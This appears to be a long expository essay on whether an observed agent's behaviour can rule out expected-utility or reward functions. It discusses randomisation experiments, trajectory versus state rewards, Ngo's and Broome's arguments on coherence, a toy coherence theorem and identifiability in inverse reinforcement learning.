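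A well-known objection is that the mother can't stick to her plan. Suppose the coin lands heads, so the first child should get the treat. If flipping was better than handing over the treat a minute ago, it should still be better now, so she should flip again, and keep flipping. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second flip after heads would be unfair, because the second child would win on tails and also in half of the cases where the coin first landed heads, for an overall chance of three-quarters. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the treat belongs to the first child once the coin has landed. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more broadly that if an agent values a prospect in its own right, and not only for what it may lead to, its behaviour over a sequence of choices can't show that it is irrational.

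The observer still has this difficulty, whoever is right. A toss shows that the axioms and the strict ranking can't both be true of the agent, and if the agent resembles the mother, it may be the axioms that are false.

Other departures from expected utility theory have the opposite implication. *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (Doody 2023) starts from the intuition that an agent may flip a coin between two options it likes equally. Expected utility theory permits this, but risk-weighted expected utility theory, a rival that allows for a stronger aversion to risk, often forbids it when the tied options are themselves gambles.

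### Experiments on choosing at random

In practice, people choose coin flips, and sometimes pay for them. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) tested 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, on ten questions. Each question offered two lotteries that paid tokens, worth five cents each, according to the roll of a four-sided die. In three questions one lottery was better by any standard (a certain 103 tokens against a certain 98, for example), and in three more one was clearly more attractive. The other four were "hard". In one of these, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, and the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

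In the first part, the subjects answered each question four times, far apart and without being told it would return. On one of those four occasions, they could also pay one token to have the computer choose the lottery by flipping a fair coin. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row and knew about the repetition. The experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round from the two parts, so that nobody had a reason to spread risk by choosing different lotteries.

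When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the subjects gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repetitions were consecutive, 71% still did, almost always on hard questions. They took a median of seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds for each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers to consecutive repetitions said they had done so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify. Only one said the two options were equally good.

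Varied answers alone don't refute expected utility, because a subject who is indifferent between two lotteries may pick either each time. Agranov and Ortoleva doubt this explanation, since exact indifference should be rare and differences in expected utility did not account for the pattern. The paid coin is a stricter test. If more money is always better, expected utility implies that paying a token to let a coin decide is worse than choosing the better lottery, or either one if they tie. Yet 29% of subjects paid for the coin at least once.

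However, the fee was only five cents, and it applied only if that round was the one in 61 that counted. A subject who ignored such a small sum could still have been indifferent. Some of the choices also look like mistakes or curiosity, because 4% of the subjects paid for the coin on a question where one lottery was better by any standard. Three shorter experiments used higher stakes or different subject matter, but had no paid coin. With stakes ten times as high, 13 of 26 students varied their answers over three consecutive repetitions. So did 16 of 47 choosing between payments at different dates, and 24 of 57 choosing between ways of dividing money among three people.

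Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model in which a person has several utility functions for money and judges each lottery by the least favourable one. Suppose lottery p is worth a certain $10 and lottery q a certain $2 under one function, and the reverse under a second. The person then values each lottery at $2. A coin flip between them is worth between $2 and $10 under both functions, so the person prefers it to either lottery. Such a person violates the independence axiom, and the model correctly predicts that subjects who vary their answers are also more likely to make the Allais choices.

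Their 2022 overview mentions another possibility, that people sometimes randomise because they can't compare two options, which would violate completeness instead. It also describes an experiment that resembles Machina's example of the parent. Subjects could keep €7.50 and leave another person with nothing, have €5 go to each of them, or flip a coin between the two. About a third chose the coin, but only 6% did when both options were goods for themselves.

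Researchers still disagree about how much of this behaviour reflects a real preference. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) treats the results as support for deliberate randomisation. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original finding and could not explain it by task difficulty or mental load. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the competing explanations and attributed most mixing to choices that vary at random, and only a small share to a taste for mixtures or to incomplete preferences. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizeable fraction of people randomise even when one option is better by any standard, which most preference-based models can't accommodate. For those people, choosing a coin flip between X and Y would be poor evidence that they rank X and Y equally.

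## One long trajectory that returns to the same states

When results are certain, a utility function over whole state sequences can always rank the observed run first. A utility function built from state rewards can't always do this, because a few numbers determine the value of every possible run. If an agent leaves a state and later returns to it, its run may rule out any rewards that differ between states.

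### Adding up fixed rewards

Let the rewards for A and B be a and b. The agent starts in A and makes two moves, following the trajectory ABA, which is worth 2a + b. It could have stayed in A for 3a, so ABA is optimal only if b is at least as large as a. It could also have stayed in B after its first move, for a total of a + 2b, so a must be at least as large as b. Both conditions hold only if a = b, so ABA is optimal only under a constant reward.

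The return to A isn't necessary, because AAB always has the same value as ABA and also requires A and B to have equal rewards. An agent that prefers B should go there at once and stay, and an agent that prefers A should never leave. Only two of the 1,024 possible state sequences over ten moves are compatible with unequal rewards.

Discounting makes no difference if every step shrinks later rewards by the same factor γ. ABA is then worth a + γb + γ²a. Comparing it with AAA still gives b ≥ a, and comparing it with ABB still gives a ≥ b.

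In larger environments, loops constrain the rewards. Suppose an agent follows a loop of states and could have stayed in any of them. Once it reaches the state with the highest reward on the loop, it could collect that reward at every remaining step. Every later state must therefore have the same reward, including the state where the loop began and ended. But the agent could have stayed in that state from the start, so all the states on the loop must have equal rewards. States off the loop can have lower rewards.

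A loop shows much less if the agent can't stay in the state it values most. Suppose a charging station ejects a robot after one step, but the robot can wait in the corridor for as long as it likes. If each step in the station is worth 5 and each step in the corridor is worth 1, the robot does best by going back and forth.

The observer also has to assume that the agent knew what B was worth. Suppose A is worth 1 and the agent thinks B is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0. If it moves to B, it can stay there if B is worth 3, for a total of 6 over two moves, or return to A if B is worth 0, for a total of 1. Moving to B therefore averages 3.5, compared with 2 for staying in A. An agent that moves to B, finds that it is worth 0 and returns to A has acted optimally, even though its rewards for A and B differ.

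### Rewards that change with time

The refutation also fails if the rewards can change from step to step, as they can in Drago, Mussi and Metelli's *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. If B is worth 2 after the first move, A is worth 1 after the second, and everything else is worth 0, then ABA is worth 3, ABB 2, AAA 1 and AAB 0. This is a strict ranking with the observed run, ABA, on top. We can fit any other run the same way, by rewarding each state at the step when the agent was in it. The function depends only on which states occur and when, so it is environment-based.

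Rewards of this kind still can't represent every ranking. For two moves from A, they always satisfy

u(AAA) + u(ABB) = u(AAB) + u(ABA),

because each side contains the same rewards. An agent that likes both AAA and ABB better than either of the other two sequences therefore has no such rewards. But one run can't reveal that preference, since any of the four sequences can still come first.

A utility function over whole trajectories has no such limit. Drago and colleagues still look for summed rewards that approximate it, because finding the best policy for a general utility function is intractable and summed rewards allow efficient planning. That is a good reason to use a sum when designing a system, but it isn't evidence that a person, or an agent someone else built, values trajectories that way.

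### The axioms behind a sum

The four VNM axioms don't imply that utility is a sum. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) worked out what has to be added to them to make it one. They take finite trajectories as the outcomes and point out that the VNM axioms alone allow any ordering of them. In their example, an agent that reaches a junction by one of two routes may prefer one exit if it took the first route and the other exit if it took the second.

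An axiom they call memorylessness forbids this. If two lotteries start from the same state, the agent's preference between them can't depend on how it got there. Preferences satisfy this axiom and the VNM axioms exactly when a utility function of the following form represents them:

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

Here t is the first transition (a state, an action and the next state), and τ is the rest of the trajectory. Each transition has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), which scales the value of everything after it.

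The multiplier is enough to make the round trip ABA optimal. Suppose a step that ends in A is worth 1 but multiplies the value of all later steps by 0.2, while a step that ends in B is worth 0.5 and leaves later values unchanged. ABA is then worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while AAA is worth 1.2, AAB 1.1 and ABB 1. ABA is therefore strictly best, and no two sequences tie.

To remove the multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries that start there, and let N and K be any other lotteries. Additivity requires that

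p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. If N and K are the same lottery, this reduces to memorylessness. If they differ, they act as fixed weights on a scale. The advantage of continuing with L rather than M has to balance the same difference between N and K whatever happened earlier, so its size can't depend on the past. Every multiplier can then be set to 1, and the utility of a trajectory is the sum of its transition rewards.

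Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, arrive at a similar condition by thinking about delay. They note that the VNM axioms already give a sum of sorts, because we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the entire history. To make it depend only on the latest step, they add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. In the simplest case, where γ is 1, it says that for any two histories h₁ and h₂ and any transition t,

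½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁.

The agent has an even chance of getting h₁ or h₂, and it goes through t before one of them. The axiom requires it to be indifferent to which history t delays, even if it strongly prefers h₁. In the general version, t can also shrink the value of what follows by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which would permit the multipliers that resolved the problem with ABA. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the VNM axioms, the version with γ always equal to 1 is equivalent to additivity.

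Some ordinary goals violate these conditions. One of their examples is taking opposite actions in two states. The value of the second action then depends on the first, and no reward for individual steps can express that.

Even assuming additivity, ABA doesn't rule out a utility function, because the rewards in both papers can depend on more than the state the agent arrives in. If switching is worth 1 in either direction and staying is worth 0, ABA is worth 2, more than every other sequence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a version of Shah's construction, with a reward of +1 for following a fixed rule and −1 for breaking it. To restrict rewards to states, the observer must also assume that the reward for a transition depends only on where it leads.

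A slightly longer run can also rule out transition rewards, assuming no two transitions have the same reward. Suppose the agent makes four moves and produces AABBA, staying once in A, staying once in B and crossing once in each direction. It could have produced AAABA, which has the same two crossings but both stays in A, or ABBBA, which has both stays in B. AABBA is optimal only if staying in A and staying in B have the same reward, which contradicts the assumption.

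So AABBA rules out the combination of the VNM axioms, additivity and strict transition rewards. ABA rules out the combination of the VNM axioms, additivity, rewards that depend only on the state reached, and different rewards for A and B. In both cases, an observer can keep all four VNM axioms by giving up one of the other assumptions.

Adding a stronger axiom can also make a round trip easier to explain. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strongest condition, path-obliviousness, applies to goals where only the result counts, as in chess or tennis but not figure skating. Under this condition, each state has a number called its potential, and a trajectory's value is the potential of its last state minus that of its first. For trajectories that start in A, only the final state matters, so ABA is consistent with a strict preference for A over B, as before.

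### A round trip at $50 a leg

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo discusses an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The VNM axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, so he needs a further definition of coherence to judge behaviour over time, and he considers two.

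In one definition, the outcomes are states of the world at an instant. Each state has a fixed value, and its utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. An agent is coherent if some assignment of values makes every action it took the best available. This is essentially the state-reward model, and under it Ngo counts the traveller as incoherent, provided that it could have stayed in any of the three cities. In the other definition, the outcomes are complete histories of the world. The traveller may then value travelling in a circle, as with the money pump, and no behaviour counts as incoherent.

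If the states are just cities, the loop proves only that the three cities have equal utility. The trip looks foolish because of the fares. Suppose the state also includes the agent's money and that, in any given city, more money is always better. The agent ended in San Francisco with $150 less than if it had stayed. Every utility function of final city and money that satisfies this assumption therefore assigns staying a higher utility, so the trip rules them all out, whether or not the cities have equal utility. The zero function doesn't satisfy the assumption, since it assigns the same utility to every amount of money.

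Adding up fixed rewards for place and money can't explain the trajectory either. The agent left Berkeley for San Francisco, so San Francisco at $150 down must be worth at least as much as Berkeley at $100 down. The agent could also have spent its last two steps in San Jose, so San Jose at $50 down can't be worth more than San Francisco at $150 down. At every step after the start, the agent therefore collected at most the reward for San Francisco at $150 down. If it had stayed home, it would have collected the higher reward for San Francisco with all its money.

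But the trip doesn't refute a utility function over whole routes. A tourist might pay $150 to see San Jose and Berkeley in an afternoon and still prefer more money to less on any given route. The observer would need to see the agent turn down a cheaper way of making the same trip, such as a free bus on the same timetable, to refute that kind of function.

The assumption about money isn't part of the VNM theorem, which places no restriction on which outcomes an agent likes. An agent that wants to get rid of its money can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that falls as its bank balance rises. Ngo says the money in his example stands for anything the agent values. That makes the example more general, but an observer who uses it must already know something the agent values.

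The theorem also doesn't require an agent to keep the same utility function. A traveller whose tastes changed in San Jose might have made the right choice at every stop. Ngo mentions blackmail and brain damage as possible causes of such a change. He expects these changes to matter less for a very capable agent, because the better an agent is at achieving its goals, the more it has to lose if those goals change.

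Ngo's larger worry is that fixed values for states exclude reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world may not show whether you have succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Adding up a reward for each year doesn't capture the goal either, because 999 years would then be almost as good as 1,000, when only the full 1,000 would meet the goal. He concludes that it is more plausible to model people as caring about trajectories.

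### Whether any state comes back

Even someone who accepts state rewards may deny that the traveller returned to the state it left. The traveller is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, and the sun has moved. Ngo calls the starting state F and the final state F′. If F′ can have its own value, the trajectory is not a loop, and the argument that all the cities tie fails.

The same thing happens in the two-state environment. The trajectory ABA becomes A, B, A′. A reward of 1 for B, 2 for A′ and 0 for every other state makes this the best trajectory, if we also treat B visited immediately and B visited after a delay as different states.

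If each state includes a full memory of the path to it, state rewards can represent any utility function over state sequences of a given length. We give each possible last state the utility of the path that led there and give all earlier states 0, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole path. Ngo's definitions then allow the same behaviour, so no behaviour could refute one but not the other.

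In daily life, people ignore such small differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherent preferences, although the second time you remember refusing. He adds that no coherence condition stops an agent from caring enormously about such a memory, or about the pattern of static on a television. But the observer can't just ignore memories, because the agent that went to see what B was like came back with information. If the observer treats A and A′ as the same state, the agent's sensible exploration looks incoherent.

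Philosophers have argued over a closely related problem since John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he chooses mountaineering over staying home, which looks like a cycle. He explains that staying home would be cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. Home is therefore two outcomes, one at the top of his ranking and one at the bottom, and the cycle disappears.

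Broome worried that transitivity would constrain nothing if any difference could split an outcome in two, because every set of choices could then satisfy it. His first remedy, a principle of individuation, treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His second, a rational requirement of indifference, allows any distinction but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes unless their difference makes it rational to prefer one.

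Under the requirement of indifference, the traveller's F and F′ must have the same value if they differ only in the position of the sun, and the three cities then tie again. But a memory of Berkeley seems a reasonable thing to care about, so the requirement wouldn't obviously count against a traveller who enjoyed the trip. The requirement also has to be combined with strictness. To refute state rewards with ABA, the observer needs A and A′ to have the same value and A and B to have different values. The VNM axioms require neither, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

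Broome saw that a requirement of indifference would trouble followers of Hume who hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with each other, because it rules out particular preferences as irrational for their content. He argued that they must either accept that rationality doesn't constrain practical preferences at all or stop being Humeans.

James Dreier tried to avoid the dilemma by asking about choices that can't occur. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome", because when mountaineering is on offer, it is the alternative to staying at home. He can still say which he would prefer. If he would prefer that kind of staying at home, the distinction matters to him and his choices are rational. His choices are not rational if he hadn't noticed the cycle or doesn't care about what he turned down.

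Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for her the special relation is between Rome and home. She loves skiing, and she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would choose any kind of staying at home over the mountains, so she may fail the test. Yet her choices seem as reasonable as his. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering, because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick. She passes, but Mamou thinks the preference she reports isn't the one that justifies her cycle. Dreier could ask about every such imaginary pair, but Mamou thinks that would put an implausible burden of proof on the agent.

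A more basic difficulty for an observer with one run is that behaviour can't reveal a preference about a choice that can't arise. The traveller can't stand in San Francisco in the evening and choose whether to have spent the day there. Dreier's test could still help if the observer asked the traveller whether it would give up $150 to have made the trip, and trusted the answer. But that evidence would be testimony, and the run alone still wouldn't rule out a utility function.

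Some differences between states do deserve to count, and two examples from the economist Amartya Sen, discussed in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021), help show which. In the first, a polite guest takes the middle-sized slice of cake when there are three, but the smallest when the largest is missing. In the second, a guest accepts an invitation to tea, but stays at home if the host is offering a choice of tea or cocaine. The second guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine, just as an explorer learns something about B by visiting it. The polite guest learns nothing new and is following a rule against taking the largest slice.

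Redescribing the slices as "largest" and "next to largest" makes the polite guest consistent. Baccelli and Mongin object that this works only because the two plates no longer have comparable options, so the consistency condition has nothing to test. Moving from F to F′ makes the traveller consistent in the same way. Baccelli and Mongin don't think principles of individuation solve this problem, and they want anyone who redescribes an outcome to develop the new description into a worked-out theory. When they try this, the result is still trivial for Sen's examples and fails for the Allais paradox. In response, Wolfgang Schwarz says he would rather keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. State rewards and the assumption about money are constraints of that kind, and without such constraints a single run could not refute anything.

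### Grouping trajectories by what optimisers notice

Wei Dai, in a comment on Ngo's essay, proposed a less subjective way to decide which differences between trajectories matter. An optimisation process, such as a designer improving a machine or natural selection acting on animals, responds to some features of the world but not others. He suggested grouping two trajectories together if no optimisation process we could ever encounter is likely to distinguish between them, and treating each group as one outcome.

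His test case was an agent that twitches according to some random sequence R. No designer is likely to care about that particular sequence, so a group that contains a trajectory with R also contains trajectories with other sequences. A utility function over groups therefore can't give the highest utility to exactly the trajectories with R. This blocks Shah's construction, which rewarded an agent for exactly the actions it took.

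However, it doesn't rule out the twitching. A utility function can rank the whole group first, which makes twitching according to R one of several equally good ways to reach it. As with humming and staying, the function fits the behaviour without predicting it. And when results are certain, the observer can still rank the observed group first, however coarse the groups are.

The proposal would be stronger if it grouped states that optimisation processes are unlikely to distinguish. If no such process is likely to respond to the position of the sun, F and F′ count as the same state, and the trajectory returns to it. The observer could then refute unequal rewards for the cities or, if optimisers in that world reliably favour more money, a utility function of final place and money. But these refutations would depend on which optimisation processes exist and what they respond to. Grace argues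 that designers have incentives to make agents more coherent and that selection also favours coherence. AI Impacts cautions that the resulting pressure may often be too weak to matter. Ngo replied to Wei Dai that if the argument rests on empirical facts about which goals to expect, appealing to coherence adds very little.

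## The agent's whole policy

An observer who knows the agent's whole policy has far more evidence than one run provides. If the agent is a computer program, the observer may be able to work out the policy from the code, or start copies of the program in every state and watch them. This extra evidence matters because choices within one run never conflict when results are certain, but choices in situations the run never reaches can.

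When the whole policy is known, a utility function fits only if the policy is optimal from every situation, including those the agent would never get into by itself. The zero utility function still fits, so a policy can't rule out all utility functions over the environment, but it may rule out all the non-constant ones of a given kind.

### Utility over the final state

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result of this type for utility functions that depend only on the state at a final time T. At each time step before T, the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the two together determine the next state. The policy may depend on both the state and the time.

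We can calculate backwards how much each earlier state is worth. At time T, the value V[S, T] of a state S is its utility. At any earlier time,

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t + 1],

where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when each of its moves leads to a state with the highest value available.

The essay's example is an agent that always stays where it is, although it could go anywhere. If three states, A, B and C, have utilities 2, 1 and 0, then all three have value 2 at every step before the end, because the agent can move to A from any of them. Staying is optimal in A, but an agent that always stays in B ends with 1 and one that always stays in C ends with 0, so these utilities don't fit the agent's policy. Always staying is optimal from every state only if no final state is better than another, so all three must have the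 same utility.

Suppose the observer sees only one run of this agent, AAA. The observer learns that A is at least as good as B and C, which leaves two of the six strict rankings of the three states. A run starting in B would leave a different two, and a run starting in C would leave the remaining two. No strict ranking therefore fits all three runs, even though each run fits two rankings on its own.

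The general proof involves looking for conflicts like this. Suppose that at time t − 1 the agent could reach both X and Y from either of two states, and that its policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. Going to X is optimal only if V[X, t] ≥ V[Y, t], and going to Y only if V[Y, t] ≥ V[X, t], so if the policy is optimal, the two values are equal. An agent that follows an optimal policy from X ends in a final state with utility V[X, t], and the same holds for Y, so the final states it reaches from X and Y must have the same utility. If they are different states, the agent has, in the essay's terms, an inconsistent revealed preference between them.

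These ties can form chains. Suppose A, B and C are three rooms in a row, and the agent has one move left, to stay or go next door. If its policy is to stay in whichever room it is in, A ties with B and B ties with C. So A also ties with C, although the agent never gets to choose between them. If the ties connect all the final states, only a uniform utility function fits.

The theorem's converse is that some non-uniform function fits whenever the ties leave at least two groups of final states unconnected. The policy's choices between any two of these groups always favor the same one, so we can number the groups so that the policy always prefers the higher number, and use the numbers as utilities. This works only if the groups form no cycle, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A cycle forces ties just as a direct conflict does, and it counts as an inconsistency in the proof, although the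 essay's definition mentions only pairs.

The refutation therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy. Suppose there are only two rooms, A and B, and the door between them opens only from A. Staying in A shows that the agent finds A at least as good as B, but an agent in B cannot leave, so staying there shows nothing about its preferences. A utility of 1 for A and 0 for B is consistent with staying in either room.

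The theorem still holds approximately if the agent makes small mistakes. If every choice is within ε of the best available, a conflict shows only that two utilities differ by at most ε. In the row of three rooms, A and C could then differ by up to 2ε. According to the essay, the proof fails completely if the agent can't see the whole state, because it no longer makes sense to assign values to earlier states.

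The proof uses neither probability nor the VNM axioms of continuity and independence. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that it assumes a utility function, whereas coherence theorems usually start from preferences and prove that one exists. The commenter later said they had misunderstood the essay's aim. The objection is still relevant here, because a policy that rules out non-uniform utilities over final states need not violate VNM. For example, an agent that is indifferent between all final states can stay wherever it is.

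### One point for each matching step

The result also depends on the restriction to final states. Suppose instead that utility can depend on the whole state sequence, with one point for each step the policy would have taken. For the agent that always stays, each step that leaves the state unchanged earns a point, so AAA earns 2, AAB and ABB earn 1, and ABA earns 0.

The policy is optimal from any state at any time, because following it earns a point at every remaining step and going anywhere else loses at least one. The function doesn't depend on actions, since in a deterministic environment the states alone show whether a step matched the policy. It is also non-constant if the agent can ever choose between two next states. So in any deterministic environment with such a choice, every policy that depends only on the time and the states so far is optimal for some non-constant utility function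 over the environment.

The points have to be for steps from one state to another, because rewards for individual states would not be enough, even if they could change with time. Such rewards can fit any single run, as the previous section showed, but they can fit an agent that stays put whichever of the three states it is in only if every state has the same reward at each step after the start. Otherwise the agent should go to whichever state has the highest reward at the next step.

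A policy can also make the matching construction fail if it depends on the agent's own past actions. Suppose the agent starts in A in the two-state environment with humming and makes two moves. If it hums first, it would then switch, producing the state sequence AAB. If it stays first, it would stay again, producing AAA. The state sequence after the first move is AA in both cases, so a utility function over the environment that fits the policy must give AAB and AAA the same utility. This policy therefore rules out every strict ranking of state sequences, which no single run could do if the results of the agent's actions were certain. A non-constant function still fits, for example one that gives 1 to AAA and AAB and 0 to ABA and ABB.

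### Utility at a distance

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* acknowledges that every policy is optimal for some non-trivial rewards if we may choose the rewards at each step freely. It argues that coherence becomes informative when an agent acts now to influence something far away in time. The essay compares this to electric fields, which can take any form if we place the charges freely, but are much more restricted in a vacuum, away from the charges. Similarly, the theorem restricts behaviour during the stretches of time in which nothing the agent values directly is happening. In the comments, one author added that a few rewards along the way would be acceptable, as long as enough time without rewards remained between them.

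A commenter accepted the theorem but doubted that this answer supports the usual worries about advanced AI. If coherence matters only for utility over particular things, someone still has to argue that real systems will have utilities over those things. The author replied that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximises utility over distant things. The commenter thought this left too much freedom in choosing the distant things, because any system has some long-term effects, and one can always describe them so that they look like its target.

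Other commenters asked what happens if the final state contains a record of the past. One described a building with a front door and a side door, each of which leads to Prize Room A and Prize Room B. An agent that chooses A from the front door and B from the side door appears inconsistent. But if the state records the route, "Room A from the front" and "Room A from the side" are different states, so the choices don't conflict. The agent may value having walked straight ahead, which leads to A from the front and B from the side. The author agreed that the theorem has content only if different paths can lead to the same state. If they never do, the points for matching steps are a function of the final state.

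Another commenter considered whether paths ever merge in the real world. The laws of physics preserve information, so in principle a wish never to use one's little finger is equivalent to some extremely complicated wish about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. The commenter thought this didn't matter in practice, because many paths lead to the same state as far as anyone can measure. An agent that cares about what a history ledger will contain in 2050 could do as it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, the commenter would treat the preference as one about trajectories. The author replied "Technically correct", and added that the theorem assumes an agent that can observe the entire state, which no agent can do at the level of molecules.

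This seems a reasonable defence of the theorem as a guide to long-term planning. But an observer who uses it to refute environment-based utility functions in general is also assuming that they know which features of the final state the agent could care about.

### Ng and Russell's condition

State rewards are more restrictive than functions of the whole sequence, and there is an exact test for whether they fit a policy. The test comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published it in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it. A list of state rewards R fits a policy π if and only if, for every action a,

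(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π is a table whose row for each state gives the probabilities of the agent's next state if it follows the policy. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows the policy forever. So the condition requires that, in every state, the policy leads to a next state worth at least as much on average as any other action would.

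Zero reward always satisfies it, because both sides are then zero. Amin and Singh note that researchers have known this since the problem was first formulated. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero solution "degenerate" because it makes every other policy optimal too.

In the two-state environment, with rewards a for A and b for B, staying in A for ever is worth a/(1 − γ) and staying in B for ever is worth b/(1 − γ), or 10a and 10b if γ is 0.9. For the policy of always staying in the current state, the condition is 10a − 10b ≥ 0 when the agent is in A and 10b − 10a ≥ 0 when it is in B. Both hold only if a = b. If the agent can only stay or switch, there are four policies that depend only on the current state.

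| In A | In B | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | a = b |
| switch | switch | a = b |
| switch | stay | b ≥ a |
| stay | switch | a ≥ b |

Two of the four policies thus rule out unequal rewards. If the agent that always stays starts in A, a single run shows only that a ≥ b. A single run of the agent that always switches is enough to require a = b, for the reason given in the previous section.

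Komanduru and Honorio state the condition geometrically. Each pair of a state and an alternative action defines an arrow, and a reward list fits if it makes an angle of no more than 90 degrees with every arrow. For the agent that always stays, the two arrows point in opposite directions, so the rewards must lie on the line at right angles to both, where a = b. Komanduru and Honorio also describe a case in which no non-zero reward fits. Since any constant reward satisfies the condition, we should read this as a case in which only constant rewards fit.

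In their picture, an observer should distrust a fit if the arrows leave only a line or plane of non-constant rewards. A small error in the estimated probabilities can then make those rewards stop fitting, and no finite amount of data removes this risk.

### What remains after excluding zero

Excluding constant rewards still leaves many possibilities, which Amin and Singh divide into two groups. Some rewards differ only in scale or by an added constant. This matters no more here than it does for VNM utilities, so they regard the difference as one of representation. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in some others, so further experiments can distinguish between them.

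Their example is an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is also worth something and the agent passes through it when that requires no detour. Both explanations predict the same policy in the original maze. Moving the walls distinguishes them, because the agent then goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

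Amin and Singh show that an observer who can design any environment needs only a few of them to learn an agent's rewards. To compare two states, the observer lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other, as in the two-state environment. One environment can test many separate pairs at once, so repeated rounds quickly find the best and worst states. The agent then chooses between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which gives the other state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

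This is how the proof of the VNM theorem assigns utilities, with the best and worst states in place of mangoes and durians. With 1,024 states, ten environments are enough to find the best state and ten to find the worst. Ten more are then enough to find the rewards of all the other states to within about 0.001.

When the observer can only rearrange walls, the method is less exact. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, with rewards between 0 and 10, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even with the best analysis of a single maze.

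No series of experiments can rule out the zero function. An indifferent agent may behave in every environment as though it had some particular non-constant reward, so Amin and Singh allow their method to return any answer for such an agent. But experiments can rule out the non-constant rewards. If the agent heads for A in one environment and for B in another when it could have stayed in either, the rewards of A and B must be equal (a = b), provided its reward function was the same both times.

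### When the agent is noisy

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that has some chance of taking each action but takes better ones more often. If such an agent can get from any state to any other, it will eventually try every action in every state many times, so one long enough run reveals its whole policy.

If rewards can depend on actions, the policy still can't rule out a reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that for any such policy and any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one set of rewards produces both. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy determines only n(k − 1) quantities and leaves n free. An agent may be drawn to a state by the immediate reward or by what it can do afterwards, and its policy alone doesn't show which.

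State rewards, however, fit only some noisy policies. In the two-state environment, switching in A and staying in B both lead to B, while staying in A and switching in B both lead to A. If reward depends only on the state, the agent must choose B with the same probability from either state. An agent that stays 90% of the time in both states breaks this rule, so no state reward fits it. Even a reward of zero everywhere fails, because this kind of noisy agent would choose each action half the time if it were indifferent. Ruling out the zero reward depends on the assumption about noise, since the VNM axioms allow an indifferent agent to stay every time. Any finite run has a nonzero probability under every reward, so in practice the evidence can only make state rewards very unlikely.

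An agent that chooses B 90% of the time from both states does fit, and its policy shows that the reward for B exceeds the reward for A by exactly (λ/γ) ln 9, where λ measures how noisy the agent is. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is about 2.44. For a noiseless agent with the same tendency, the observer learns only that the reward for B is at least as large as the reward for A.

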